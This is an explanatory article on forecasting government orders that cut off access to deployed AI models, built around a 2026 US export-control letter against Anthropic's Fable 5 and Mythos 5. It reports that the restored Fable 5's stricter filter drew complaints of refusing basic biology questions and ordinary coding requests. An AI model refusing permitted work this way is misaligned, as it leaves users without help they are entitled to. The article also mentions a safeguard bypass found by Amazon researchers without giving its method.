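# Forecasting government orders that restrict access to deployed AI models

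## What a compelled restriction is, and the first US case

A government can order a company to cut off people's access to an AI model that the company already sells. Forecasting such orders means estimating the probability that, by a given date, a given government will legally force the developer of a given model to deny access to some or all of its users. The United States first used export controls in this way in June 2026, against two models from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. A forecaster can take most of the necessary terms from that case.

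### The June 2026 order

According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions in April, and warned that its ability to find flaws in software made it too risky to distribute more widely. On 9 June the company released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters that block certain requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to vetted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, which use it to defend computer systems.

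Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic they had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the finding reached the government partly by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

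On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic left it up. At 5:21 pm Eastern time the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It was an *is-informed letter*, with which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for named exports, effective at once and without public rulemaking. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, its own foreign employees included. The part about foreigners living in America relied on the idea of a *deemed export*: US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's country. (Lawyers doubt that using a model over the internet counts as a "release" at all, for reasons that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access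 to Fable an Export?* sets out.)

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 was unavailable by about ten that night. The company's other models kept running.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June and dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. A further letter on 30 June ended the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back to the public on 1 July. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos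 5* (2026) puts the standoff at 18 days. The public went without Fable 5 for about 19 days, while the approved users of Mythos 5 were cleared after 14. A forecast of how long a restriction will last therefore has to specify which users it covers.

### Two accounts of one Friday

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who had earlier run the administration's AI policy, published the government's account on X that weekend. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the model or take it down. He said Amodei refused and the administration then "reluctantly" issued the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's description of the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut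 down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House officials also called the order a last resort after hours of asking. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a quick fix or a pause in access would have prevented the order.

Lutnick gave a broader reason in the letter. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

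A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to remove the models, with no detail beyond a "national security threat". That night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It concluded that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process with clear rules, but thought this order fell well short of that.

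Both accounts agree that Amazon's report existed, that officials wanted Fable 5 fixed or taken down before they wrote any letter, and that the model was still up at 5:21 pm. They disagree about how serious the bypass was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. On seriousness, the published evidence favours Anthropic. The company later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single working demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with its contents. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report. Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body,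 does the government's assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This counts against the official account but doesn't disprove it, because an official could think the filters excellent and still judge the model too dangerous to rely on them.

The motive for the order matters to a forecaster because it determines how far the case applies to other companies. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration for months. It had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, including autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a "supply-chain risk". If that dispute caused the June order, the risk to other developers is small. Sacks denied any connection. An administration official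 told Axios that the test was capability, and that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the government first. If that was the reason, the risk extends to every company whose models reach that level.

Some evidence supports a third reading, that the problem was trust over this particular model. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, report that officials were annoyed when Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. One of them was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a global telecoms firm once the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. On this reading, Amazon's report triggered an order that some officials had wanted for weeks.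 Yet a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, so the officials who wanted controls had evidently not yet prevailed on 9 June.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new filter aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that some users soon complained that the restored Fable 5 was worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

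Alongside the filter Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
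- It will set up teams and reserve computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. No such scale existed in June, which partly explains why the two sides disagreed over whether the same report described a cyber weapon or a minor problem.

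### Deployed, compelled, over-complied

A *deployed model* is an AI model that paying customers or the public can already use through an app, a programming interface or downloaded weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy). Fable 5 clearly qualified from 9 June. Mythos 5 also qualified, because outside organisations were using it, although the public was not.

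A *compelled restriction* is a legally binding government act that limits who may use a deployed model, where, or for what. Lutnick's letter was a compelled restriction, but the 1 pm call was not, because it was not binding. If Anthropic had given way at 2:30 pm, users would still have lost Fable 5, but through a *requested restriction*, a limit that a company adopts because a government asked, without a binding order. OpenAI accepted one that same month, when it limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the administration's request. A count of binding orders therefore misses the cases where the threat of an order was enough, and it will miss more of them as companies learn from what happened in June.

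The definition also has a borderline case on the other side. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon's designation kept the models out of defence contractors' work for the military. An agency that stops using a product is acting as a customer, which most people wouldn't call restricting access. An instruction that also binds private contractors is harder to exclude. Forecasters can reasonably include or exclude it, provided they decide before they start counting.

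*Over-compliance* is when a company restricts more than an order demands, usually because it cannot apply the order narrowly. Lutnick's letter did not cover an American using Fable 5 at home in Ohio, but that person lost access anyway. Forecasters therefore need to estimate both the chance of an order and the chance of over-compliance. Suppose the chance of an order against a given model this year is 6%, and the chance that its developer responds by switching the model off for everyone is 50%. A foreign customer then has a 6% chance of losing the model, and an American customer a 3% chance.

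### The forecaster's vocabulary

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in comparable past situations. Suppose officials had received 50 credible complaints about flaws in the safeguards of deployed models and had responded to 2 of them with binding orders. The base rate would be 2 in 50, or 4%, and a forecaster who knew nothing else would start with a 4% chance that the next complaint would lead to an order.

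The *reference class* is the set of past situations chosen as comparable, and choosing it can affect the forecast more than any later step. If 100 models were on sale in the United States in June and the order restricted 2 of them, the rate was 2%. If only 5 of the 100 had hacking skills that worried security officials, the rate among those was 2 in 5, or 40%. Both calculations are correct, but the larger class is full of models that no official would consider restricting, and the rate in the smaller class would change sharply if a single letter had not been sent. One letter covered both models, so counting 2 restrictions counts the same decision twice.

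A count of models also leaves out how long each was at risk. *Exposure* includes this. It is the amount of time, or the number of models or countries observed over time, in which the event could have happened. Twenty models on sale for six months each and ten on sale for two years each give 10 + 20 = 30 model-years. Fable 5 had only three days of exposure, less than a hundredth of a model-year, when the letter came.

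Divide events by exposure and the result is a *hazard rate*, the expected number of events per unit of exposure. Three orders in 30 model-years make a rate of 0.1 per model-year. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one order in a period of *t* years is

1 − e^(−0.1 × *t*)

which comes to 2.5% for three months, 9.5% for a year and 39% for five years. The same formula shows why a question about one named model differs so much from a question about any model. Ten models watched for a year add up to 10 model-years, and the chance that at least one of them meets an order is 63%. That last figure is too high if orders tend to hit several models at once, as the June letter did. And the constant rate is itself doubtful. An order on the third day after release hints that the danger may be greatest when a model is new, though one case can do no more than hint.

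*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of 40 possible orders should see about 4 of them issued. If 12 are issued, the events they rated at 10% happened 30% of the time. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so an analyst who put the chance of an order against Fable 5 at 2% on 11 June, the day before it was issued, may still have been perfectly calibrated.

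The *Brier score* measures a single forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the order comes and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't. When events are rare, average scores can barely distinguish a forecaster who gives them a small chance from one who rules them out. Suppose one of 20 questions resolves yes. A forecaster who answers 5% every time averages 0.0475, and one who answers 0% every time averages 0.05. The scores are almost equal, although the second forecaster called all 20 events impossible and one of them happened.

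As of 11 June, the United States had never used export controls to pull a widely used AI model. A few years without a case is poor evidence that the risk is zero, so a forecaster has to borrow rates from similar older practices, such as export controls on encryption, bans on apps, and sanctions on software.

### Who needs the number

A business that has built its work on one model has to decide whether to pay for a standby. If three weeks without the model would cost $500,000 and keeping a second supplier ready costs $20,000 a year, the standby is worth buying if the yearly chance of losing access is above 4%. With the 6% chance of an order used above, the foreign customer should buy it, while the American customer, at 3%, should not. One company harmed in June, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends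 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

A developer that can tell foreign users from American ones could obey an order like Lutnick's without cutting off everyone, but checking nationality costs money and deters customers. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how likely an order is and whether the next one would again be based on nationality. Developers also have to decide how much to show the government before a release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary review that the President set up in June.

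Anthropic cited the June order in the prospectus for its stock market listing and warned that similar actions could occur again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or drop purchases, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). In such warnings, companies list whatever might hurt them without saying how likely it is, so investors who want to price the shares have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

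Officials outside the United States need a longer view than any of these. In remarks collected in Nolan's June report, the British MP Al Carns pointed out that UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, and the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity. A health ministry choosing between an American model and a home-grown or downloadable one will live with the choice for years, so it should focus on the risk over five years rather than three months. At a constant hazard rate, a 2.5% risk over three months becomes 39% over five years.

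## Writing a question that can be settled

The question "Will the government restrict an AI model?" has several correct answers for June 2026, depending on what counts as a restriction. A forecaster who counts every limit on access finds two companies affected, Anthropic and OpenAI. One who counts binding orders finds only Lutnick's letter. One who counts orders to take a model away from Americans finds none, because the letter covered only foreign nationals. The probability therefore depends on the *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether a forecast question ends in yes or no, even before any evidence comes in.

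### An order or a request

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the strongest of which is called Sol. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that only customers approved by the administration could use Sol, and that OpenAI named none of the roughly 20. OpenAI, however, wrote that it was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. This wording leaves unclear whether officials picked the customers or only saw the list. The Next Web (2026) reports that officials approved each customer, and that no American company had launched a frontier model on such terms before.

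Neither version involves an order. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days earlier, while Fable 5 was still offline because of Lutnick's letter, and he almost certainly knew what might follow if he refused. Sol therefore counts as a yes for a question about government limits but a no for one about binding orders.

The chance that a company restricts a model at officials' request and the chance that officials order a restriction can move further apart over time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that officials ask for a limit on a given model, companies agree three times in four, and half of the refusals lead to an order. The chance of a requested restriction is then 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%, and the chance of an order is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5%. If companies start agreeing 95% of the time, the chance of a requested restriction rises to 19% and the chance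 of an order falls to 0.5%. Customers are then slightly more likely to lose access, even though the chance of an order has fallen by four-fifths.

For most purposes, it is still better to ask about orders than requests, because an order is a signed and dated document. A request can be a phone call that the two sides remember differently, as happened on 12 June. A customer worried about losing access to a model should also forecast requests, as a separate question.

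OpenAI had not yet put Sol on general sale, so the limit slowed its launch and did not take access away from existing users. The voluntary review that Trump set up in June can last up to 30 days before a model's public release. Unless the question's criteria require that the public already had access to the model, every staged launch under that review could count as a yes.

### A model, a company, an app

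Two careful people could settle a question about "an order against a named model" in opposite ways unless the criteria explain whether naming the developer is enough. For example, the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" designation, which dates from 27 February according to the US prediction market Kalshi, applied to Anthropic as a company and affected every Claude model without singling one out.

A question about an app can also resolve differently from one about the model inside it. On 26 October the Swedish Government Offices, which serve the country's ministries, stopped staff from opening ChatGPT and Claude on work computers. InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), drawing on Swedish Radio and the broadcaster SVT, adds that some employees can still use both through an internal platform called Intric, so the office blocked the public apps but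 not the models. "Will Sweden's government block ChatGPT for its staff?" would resolve yes, but the same question about OpenAI's models would probably resolve no.

A question about one product is also weaker if it runs for a year or more, because developers rename and replace models every few months. Asking about any model on general release is safer.

### Whose access

A headline can make a workplace rule look like a national ban. *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (Euronews, 2026) describes a block that applied only to the government's employees and only to the browser versions. The government said it was concerned about information security when staff use AI from developers with which it has no formal agreement. It had already blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek, and it still allows Microsoft's Copilot. Sweden's tax agency and its board for institutional care have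 similar blocks, and the debt enforcement agency is considering one. If such rules count as restrictions, Sweden alone, with ten million people, has three cases and may soon have a fourth, so the worldwide rate must be very high. A forecaster who counts workplace rules together with orders like Lutnick's will get a rate that isn't accurate for either kind of restriction.

The February designation is harder to classify because it also bound defence contractors. But they could still buy Claude for everything except military work, so the designation resembles a customer telling a supplier which tools to use on the job. Leaving it out seems reasonable, although someone forecasting Anthropic's revenue would want to include it.

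Criteria can also be too strict about which users must lose access. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the June directive did not order a general shutdown. A question that required an order against all users would have resolved no, even though every user lost access to Fable 5. Orders that shut out a particular group, such as foreign nationals or minors, are more likely, so the criteria should name the groups that count.

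### Issued, in force, obeyed

Officials can issue an order months before anyone loses access. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* records that, after the designation, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the government would keep using Anthropic's models for another six months. TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’* reports that Trump's directive called for civilian agencies to stop at once, and that the State Department moved from Claude to ChatGPT. A federal judge then blocked the directive. So a question about whether Trump would issue an order resolved yes, but whether the order would be in force on a given day depended on the court.

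Polymarket, another prediction market, dealt with this in a 2025 question about a US ban on DeepSeek. The ban had to become "legally enforceable for any amount of time" before the deadline, according to the wording on Polymarket Explorer. Under that rule, an order counts even if a judge suspends it after one day, but not if it first takes effect after the deadline. The date of issue is simpler still for estimating rates, because it depends only on officials, while the later dates also depend on judges and on how quickly a company can change its systems.

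In June the order took effect as soon as it was received, and Fable 5 became unavailable within five hours. The choice between these dates therefore hardly changed when the restriction was counted as starting, but traders found that it greatly changed when the restriction was counted as ending.

### Letters that stay private

The public learned of the 12 June letter from Anthropic, which said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Reuters later saw a copy signed by Lutnick, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to explain why its best model was no longer available. A company that could cut off only a few foreign customers would have much less reason to say anything publicly.

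A question about orders can resolve yes only if an order becomes public. If there is a 10% chance of an order and an 80% chance that such an order becomes public in time, the right forecast is 8%. Orders issued in the last weeks before the deadline have the least time to become public, which is a good reason to accept evidence for some months afterwards.

False reports can be as much of a problem as missing ones. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with nationality checks, then withdrew the claim. Octagon AI (2026), in an automated analysis of Kalshi's market, stated both that access was still suspended on 23 June and that it had returned on 18 June. A question that accepted any online report could have resolved yes nearly two weeks early.

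Some questions stay unsettled even when all the news is accurate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, asked whether Americans would regain access to Fable 5 without Anthropic first "fully" satisfying the White House's demands for nearly unbreakable safeguards and a complete account of who had received the models. People can disagree about whether the new filter on Fable 5 fully satisfied the first demand, and the officials who know what they finally accepted don't have to disclose it.

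### How the Fable 5 markets settled

Traders could bet on the end of the June restriction under several rules, which looked alike until the last day.

Polymarket's question about the directive itself would resolve Yes only if the President, the government or Anthropic officially announced that the government no longer required the company to keep all foreign nationals from public use of Fable 5. According to the full text in Polymarket Explorer's *US government rescinds Claude Fable 5 foreigner ban by…?*, a partial lifting counted if at least some foreigners regained public access. Permission for selected companies, leaks and a relaunch under another name did not count.

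Polymarket's question about customers would resolve yes only if Anthropic made the model publicly available again in the United States. According to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*, an open waiting list or a relaunch that still excluded foreigners would count, but private access would not. Kalshi similarly asked whether Anthropic would restore general access for US customers before a stated date, and it accepted reports only from a fixed list of news sources.

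Anthropic announced the end of the controls on 30 June and the return of Fable 5 on 1 July. Bove (2026) also reported this in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

| Question | What had to happen | When it happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, directive lifted | Official word that the ban on foreigners' public access was over | 30 June | "By 30 June": yes |
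| Polymarket, US customers | Public access in the United States | 1 July | "By 30 June": no. "By 1 July": yes |
| Kalshi, general access | General access for US customers | 1 July | "Before 1 July": no. "Before 10 July": yes |
| Polymarket, Mythos 5 | Access for at least one US partner that had lost it | 26 to 30 June | "By 17 July": yes |

Most of these outcomes come from applying the rules to Anthropic's dates. Three settlements are on record. Kalshi's contracts for 15 and 20 June settled as no, according to Octagon AI, and the Mythos 5 question settled as yes, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026). Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* shows that Polymarket's "by 3 July" contract on US customers stood at 99 cents on the afternoon of 1 July and had not yet settled.

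Someone who predicted exactly what the government would do, and when, could still lose money on 30 June by betting on access instead of the directive. Polymarket's "by 1 July" included that day and Kalshi's "before 1 July" did not, so two contracts with the same date in the title resolved differently. On 24 June, Polymarket traders had priced "by 30 June" at 41% and "by 1 July" at 65%, though hardly anyone had traded the first.

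Time zones can also make deadlines confusing. CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) lists the close of the "by June 30" contract as 3:59 am on 1 July UTC, which is 11:59 pm on 30 June in Washington. Orrery's page for the other 30 June contract lists a scheduled resolution time eleven hours before the deadline in the rule.

The Mythos 5 question had a confident title but a low threshold for resolution. Access counted as "restored for US customers" if one approved company regained it. On 26 June the government approved what *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes as "roughly 100 companies and federal agencies", but the public still had neither model.

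### A model question

A forecast of future US orders can start from this question:

*Will a US federal agency issue, after 6 December 2026 and before 1 January 2028, a binding order limiting who may use a named AI model already on general commercial release?*

The window runs from 7 December 2026 to 31 December 2027, Washington time, which is 390 days or 1.07 years. The question resolves yes if a single order meets all of these criteria:

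1. The order comes from an executive department, an independent federal commission or the President. An executive order that only tells agencies to act later does not count until one of them acts. Laws passed by Congress, court rulings in private lawsuits and state orders do not count.
2. Breaking the order would break the law. An is-informed letter counts, and so does a settlement that an agency issues as an enforceable order. Requests, warnings and voluntary commitments do not count, however strong the pressure behind them.
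3. The order names the model, or the app, service or developer that supplies it. A general rule for a category, such as all models above some level of computing power, does not count.
4. On the day before the order, members of the US public could get the model, free or paid, without individual approval. The developer may be American or foreign.
5. The order bars some people or organisations outside government from using the model. They may be everyone, foreign nationals, people in certain places, minors or named companies. Limits on the government's own staff and devices, or on contractors' work for the government, do not count. Nor does a demand for new filters, or the addition of a developer to the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to whom nobody may export goods, software or technology without a licence.
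6. The date on the order falls within the window. It does not matter whether the order takes effect later, a judge blocks it, the agency withdraws it, or the company shuts out more people than it had to. A change to an earlier order counts only if it shuts out additional people.
7. By 31 March 2028 the agency publishes the order, the agency or the recipient confirms it on the record, or two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Bloomberg report that their own journalists have seen it. Without such evidence the question resolves no.

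Under these criteria, the letter of 12 June would have resolved the question yes because it covered Fable 5. A letter about Mythos 5 alone would not have. The limit on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have counted because it was a request and because the public did not yet have the model. The "supply-chain risk" designation would not have counted because it covered only work for the government. Sweden's block would have been excluded for the same reason, even if a US agency had imposed it.

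## Who can order a restriction, and how fast

On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a binding order less than five hours after a first phone call. Most powers that governments could use against a deployed model are slower, because officials must first warn the developer, publish their reasons or persuade a judge.

| Power | Trigger | Warning to the developer | Public? | Whom it binds | How a court can stop it |
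|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: is-informed letter | Commerce sees an unacceptable risk that exports will reach certain military or weapons users | None | No | The company that receives it | A company can argue that the letter exceeds the statute or breaches the Constitution |
| US: technology supply-chain rules | Commerce finds an undue risk in products from a supplier under a foreign adversary's control | Normally 30 days to reply | Yes | Anyone dealing in the product in the US | Judges can review the decision and its reasons |
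| US: emergency economic powers | The President declares an emergency over a threat from abroad | None | Yes | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Judges can enforce exemptions for information and personal communication |
| US: state attorney general | A company appears to break state law, usually on consumer protection | Days or weeks, while a judge considers the request | Yes | The company, usually for that state's users | A judge has to grant the order first |
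| EU: AI Act | A general-purpose model breaks the Act's rules or poses a serious systemic risk | Normally at least 10 working days | Not always | The developer, across the EU | The EU's courts can suspend or annul the measure |
| EU: data-protection order | Unlawful use of personal data | None in urgent cases | Usually | The developer, for users in one country or several | National courts can suspend or annul it |
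| EU: Digital Services Act | Serious and repeated breaches by a very large online service | Months of investigation | Yes | The service, and firms that provide access to it | A judge has to order any block |
| UK: Online Safety Act | The regulator, Ofcom, finds that a service breaks its safety duties | Usually weeks or months | Yes | Payment firms, app stores and internet providers | A judge has to grant the order first |
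| UK: data-protection notice | Unlawful use of personal data | 24 hours in urgent cases | Usually | The developer | A tribunal can cancel it |
| China: generative AI rules | A service breaks rules on content, registration or security | No fixed period | Not always | The developer, or network operators if the service is foreign | The company can seek an official review or sue |

Only the first three could produce a yes on the model question about US federal orders.

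### American powers besides export controls

The supply-chain rules come from Executive Order 13873 of 2019 and let the Commerce Department ban dealings in products from companies controlled by an adversary such as China or Russia. The order was aimed at imports, according to Harvard Law Review, so it fits a Chinese model sold in America much better than an American model sold abroad. This power should therefore get a lot of weight in a forecast about a US ban on DeepSeek and almost none in one about Claude. Commerce has also been slow to use it. In October 2025 four committee chairmen in Congress asked the department to use these powers in sectors such as chip-making equipment and undersea cables. In July 2026 a Republican congressman was still asking Kessler why it had not, according to S&P Global.

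The emergency route is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block transactions with foreigners. The Treasury already uses it to stop Americans supplying some cloud services to Russia. The Act might also support an order cutting off foreign users of a model, but Congress has barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

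State attorneys general have to sue to get an order, usually by seeking an injunction under the state's consumer-protection law. A judge can grant a temporary injunction within days if the harm looks serious, but the lawsuit is public from the start and the injunction normally protects only that state's residents. A state is also more likely to ask for changes to how a chatbot behaves towards children than for its removal. The model question excludes state orders, so anyone who depends on a chatbot in one state needs a separate forecast.

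### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and then, under Article 93, "request" that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a forecaster should count an Article 93 request as a compelled restriction.

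The European Commission is unlikely to shut down a model suddenly. Before ordering a restriction, it must give the developer a chance to respond, normally at least ten working days, unless the matter is too urgent. It can also open a dialogue first and accept binding commitments instead of ordering a restriction. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so newer models are more exposed for now.

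Data-protection regulators can move faster. Under the EU's general data-protection law, a national regulator can temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data, and a chatbot can hardly run without processing what its users type. Italy's regulator used this power against ChatGPT in March 2023. A company with its main European office in Ireland deals mostly with the Irish regulator. Other countries' regulators can act alone only in urgent cases, on their own territory and for up to three months.

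On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission classed it as a search engine. The tier starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported more than 159 million. OpenAI got four months to start assessing and reducing risks such as illegal content and harm to minors. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover or, if serious and repeated, a ban on operating in the EU.

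ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act barely changes the chance of a ban in the next year or so. The Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X after opening a case against it, and by the end of August it had fined only three firms under the Act. The designation also covers ChatGPT but not its underlying models, so businesses could keep using OpenAI's models through the API even if a court blocked the chatbot.

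### Britain and China

Britain has no law that lets a minister withdraw a general-purpose model because it is dangerous. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services that fail to protect users from illegal or harmful content, and in serious cases it can ask a court to make payment firms, app stores and internet providers cut off a service. Ofcom applies these rules to chatbots that search the web or let users share content, but mostly not to models sold to businesses through an API. The data-protection regulator can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, and in urgent cases the company may have only 24 hours to comply.

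British officials have a power similar to the is-informed letter. They can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may help a weapons programme, or the military of a country under an arms embargo. EU countries have the same power. A British or French minister could therefore try to copy Lutnick, but would face the same question about whether using a model remotely is an export.

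China regulates its own AI services more tightly than any of these governments. Under rules in force since August 2023, a chatbot that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and an official filing before it opens to the public. Regulators can tell a developer to suspend a service that breaks the rules, and they can have network operators block a foreign one. A company can ask for an official review or sue.

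On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers installing a restricted model overseas, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The draft would therefore affect a foreign data centre that wants to install a new closed Chinese model, but it would not cut off foreign customers' remote access to a Chinese chatbot, as Lutnick's letter did for the models it covered.

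### How an is-informed letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler heads, sends the letters. BIS has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters typically required a licence for sales to particular Chinese customers with possible links to weapons programmes, and broader public restrictions often followed. The government does not publish the letters.

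Few people have to agree before a letter goes out. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the House committee in July that a letter doesn't need their formal sign-off, and that Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not go through an interagency review. Forecasters therefore can't expect leaks or delays in a formal process to warn them of a restriction.

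Export-control decisions are also hard to challenge in court. American companies usually sue agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down a decision that is arbitrary or poorly reasoned. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Act's rules on public comment and judicial review (FindLaw, *50 U.S.C. § 4821*). A company can still argue that the department went beyond its statute or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that officials judged the evidence badly.

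A Reuters report in the Miami Herald quotes the letter's threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. These penalties help explain why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone instead of trying an imperfect nationality filter.

The letter bound only Anthropic, but Greenberg Traurig warned that a customer could itself make a deemed export if its foreign staff used a restricted model indirectly, for example through a coding tool or an automated agent that passes requests to the model.

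### The two legal grounds for the June letter

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

Under section 4817, the government first identifies such technologies through a process that involves several departments and must include public comment. Commerce can then control them, and according to the text on FindLaw, it can do so provisionally by telling a particular exporter that it needs a licence. The statute therefore allows a letter to a single company, but it appears to allow one only for technology that has already been through the process, and Fable 5 had been public for three days.

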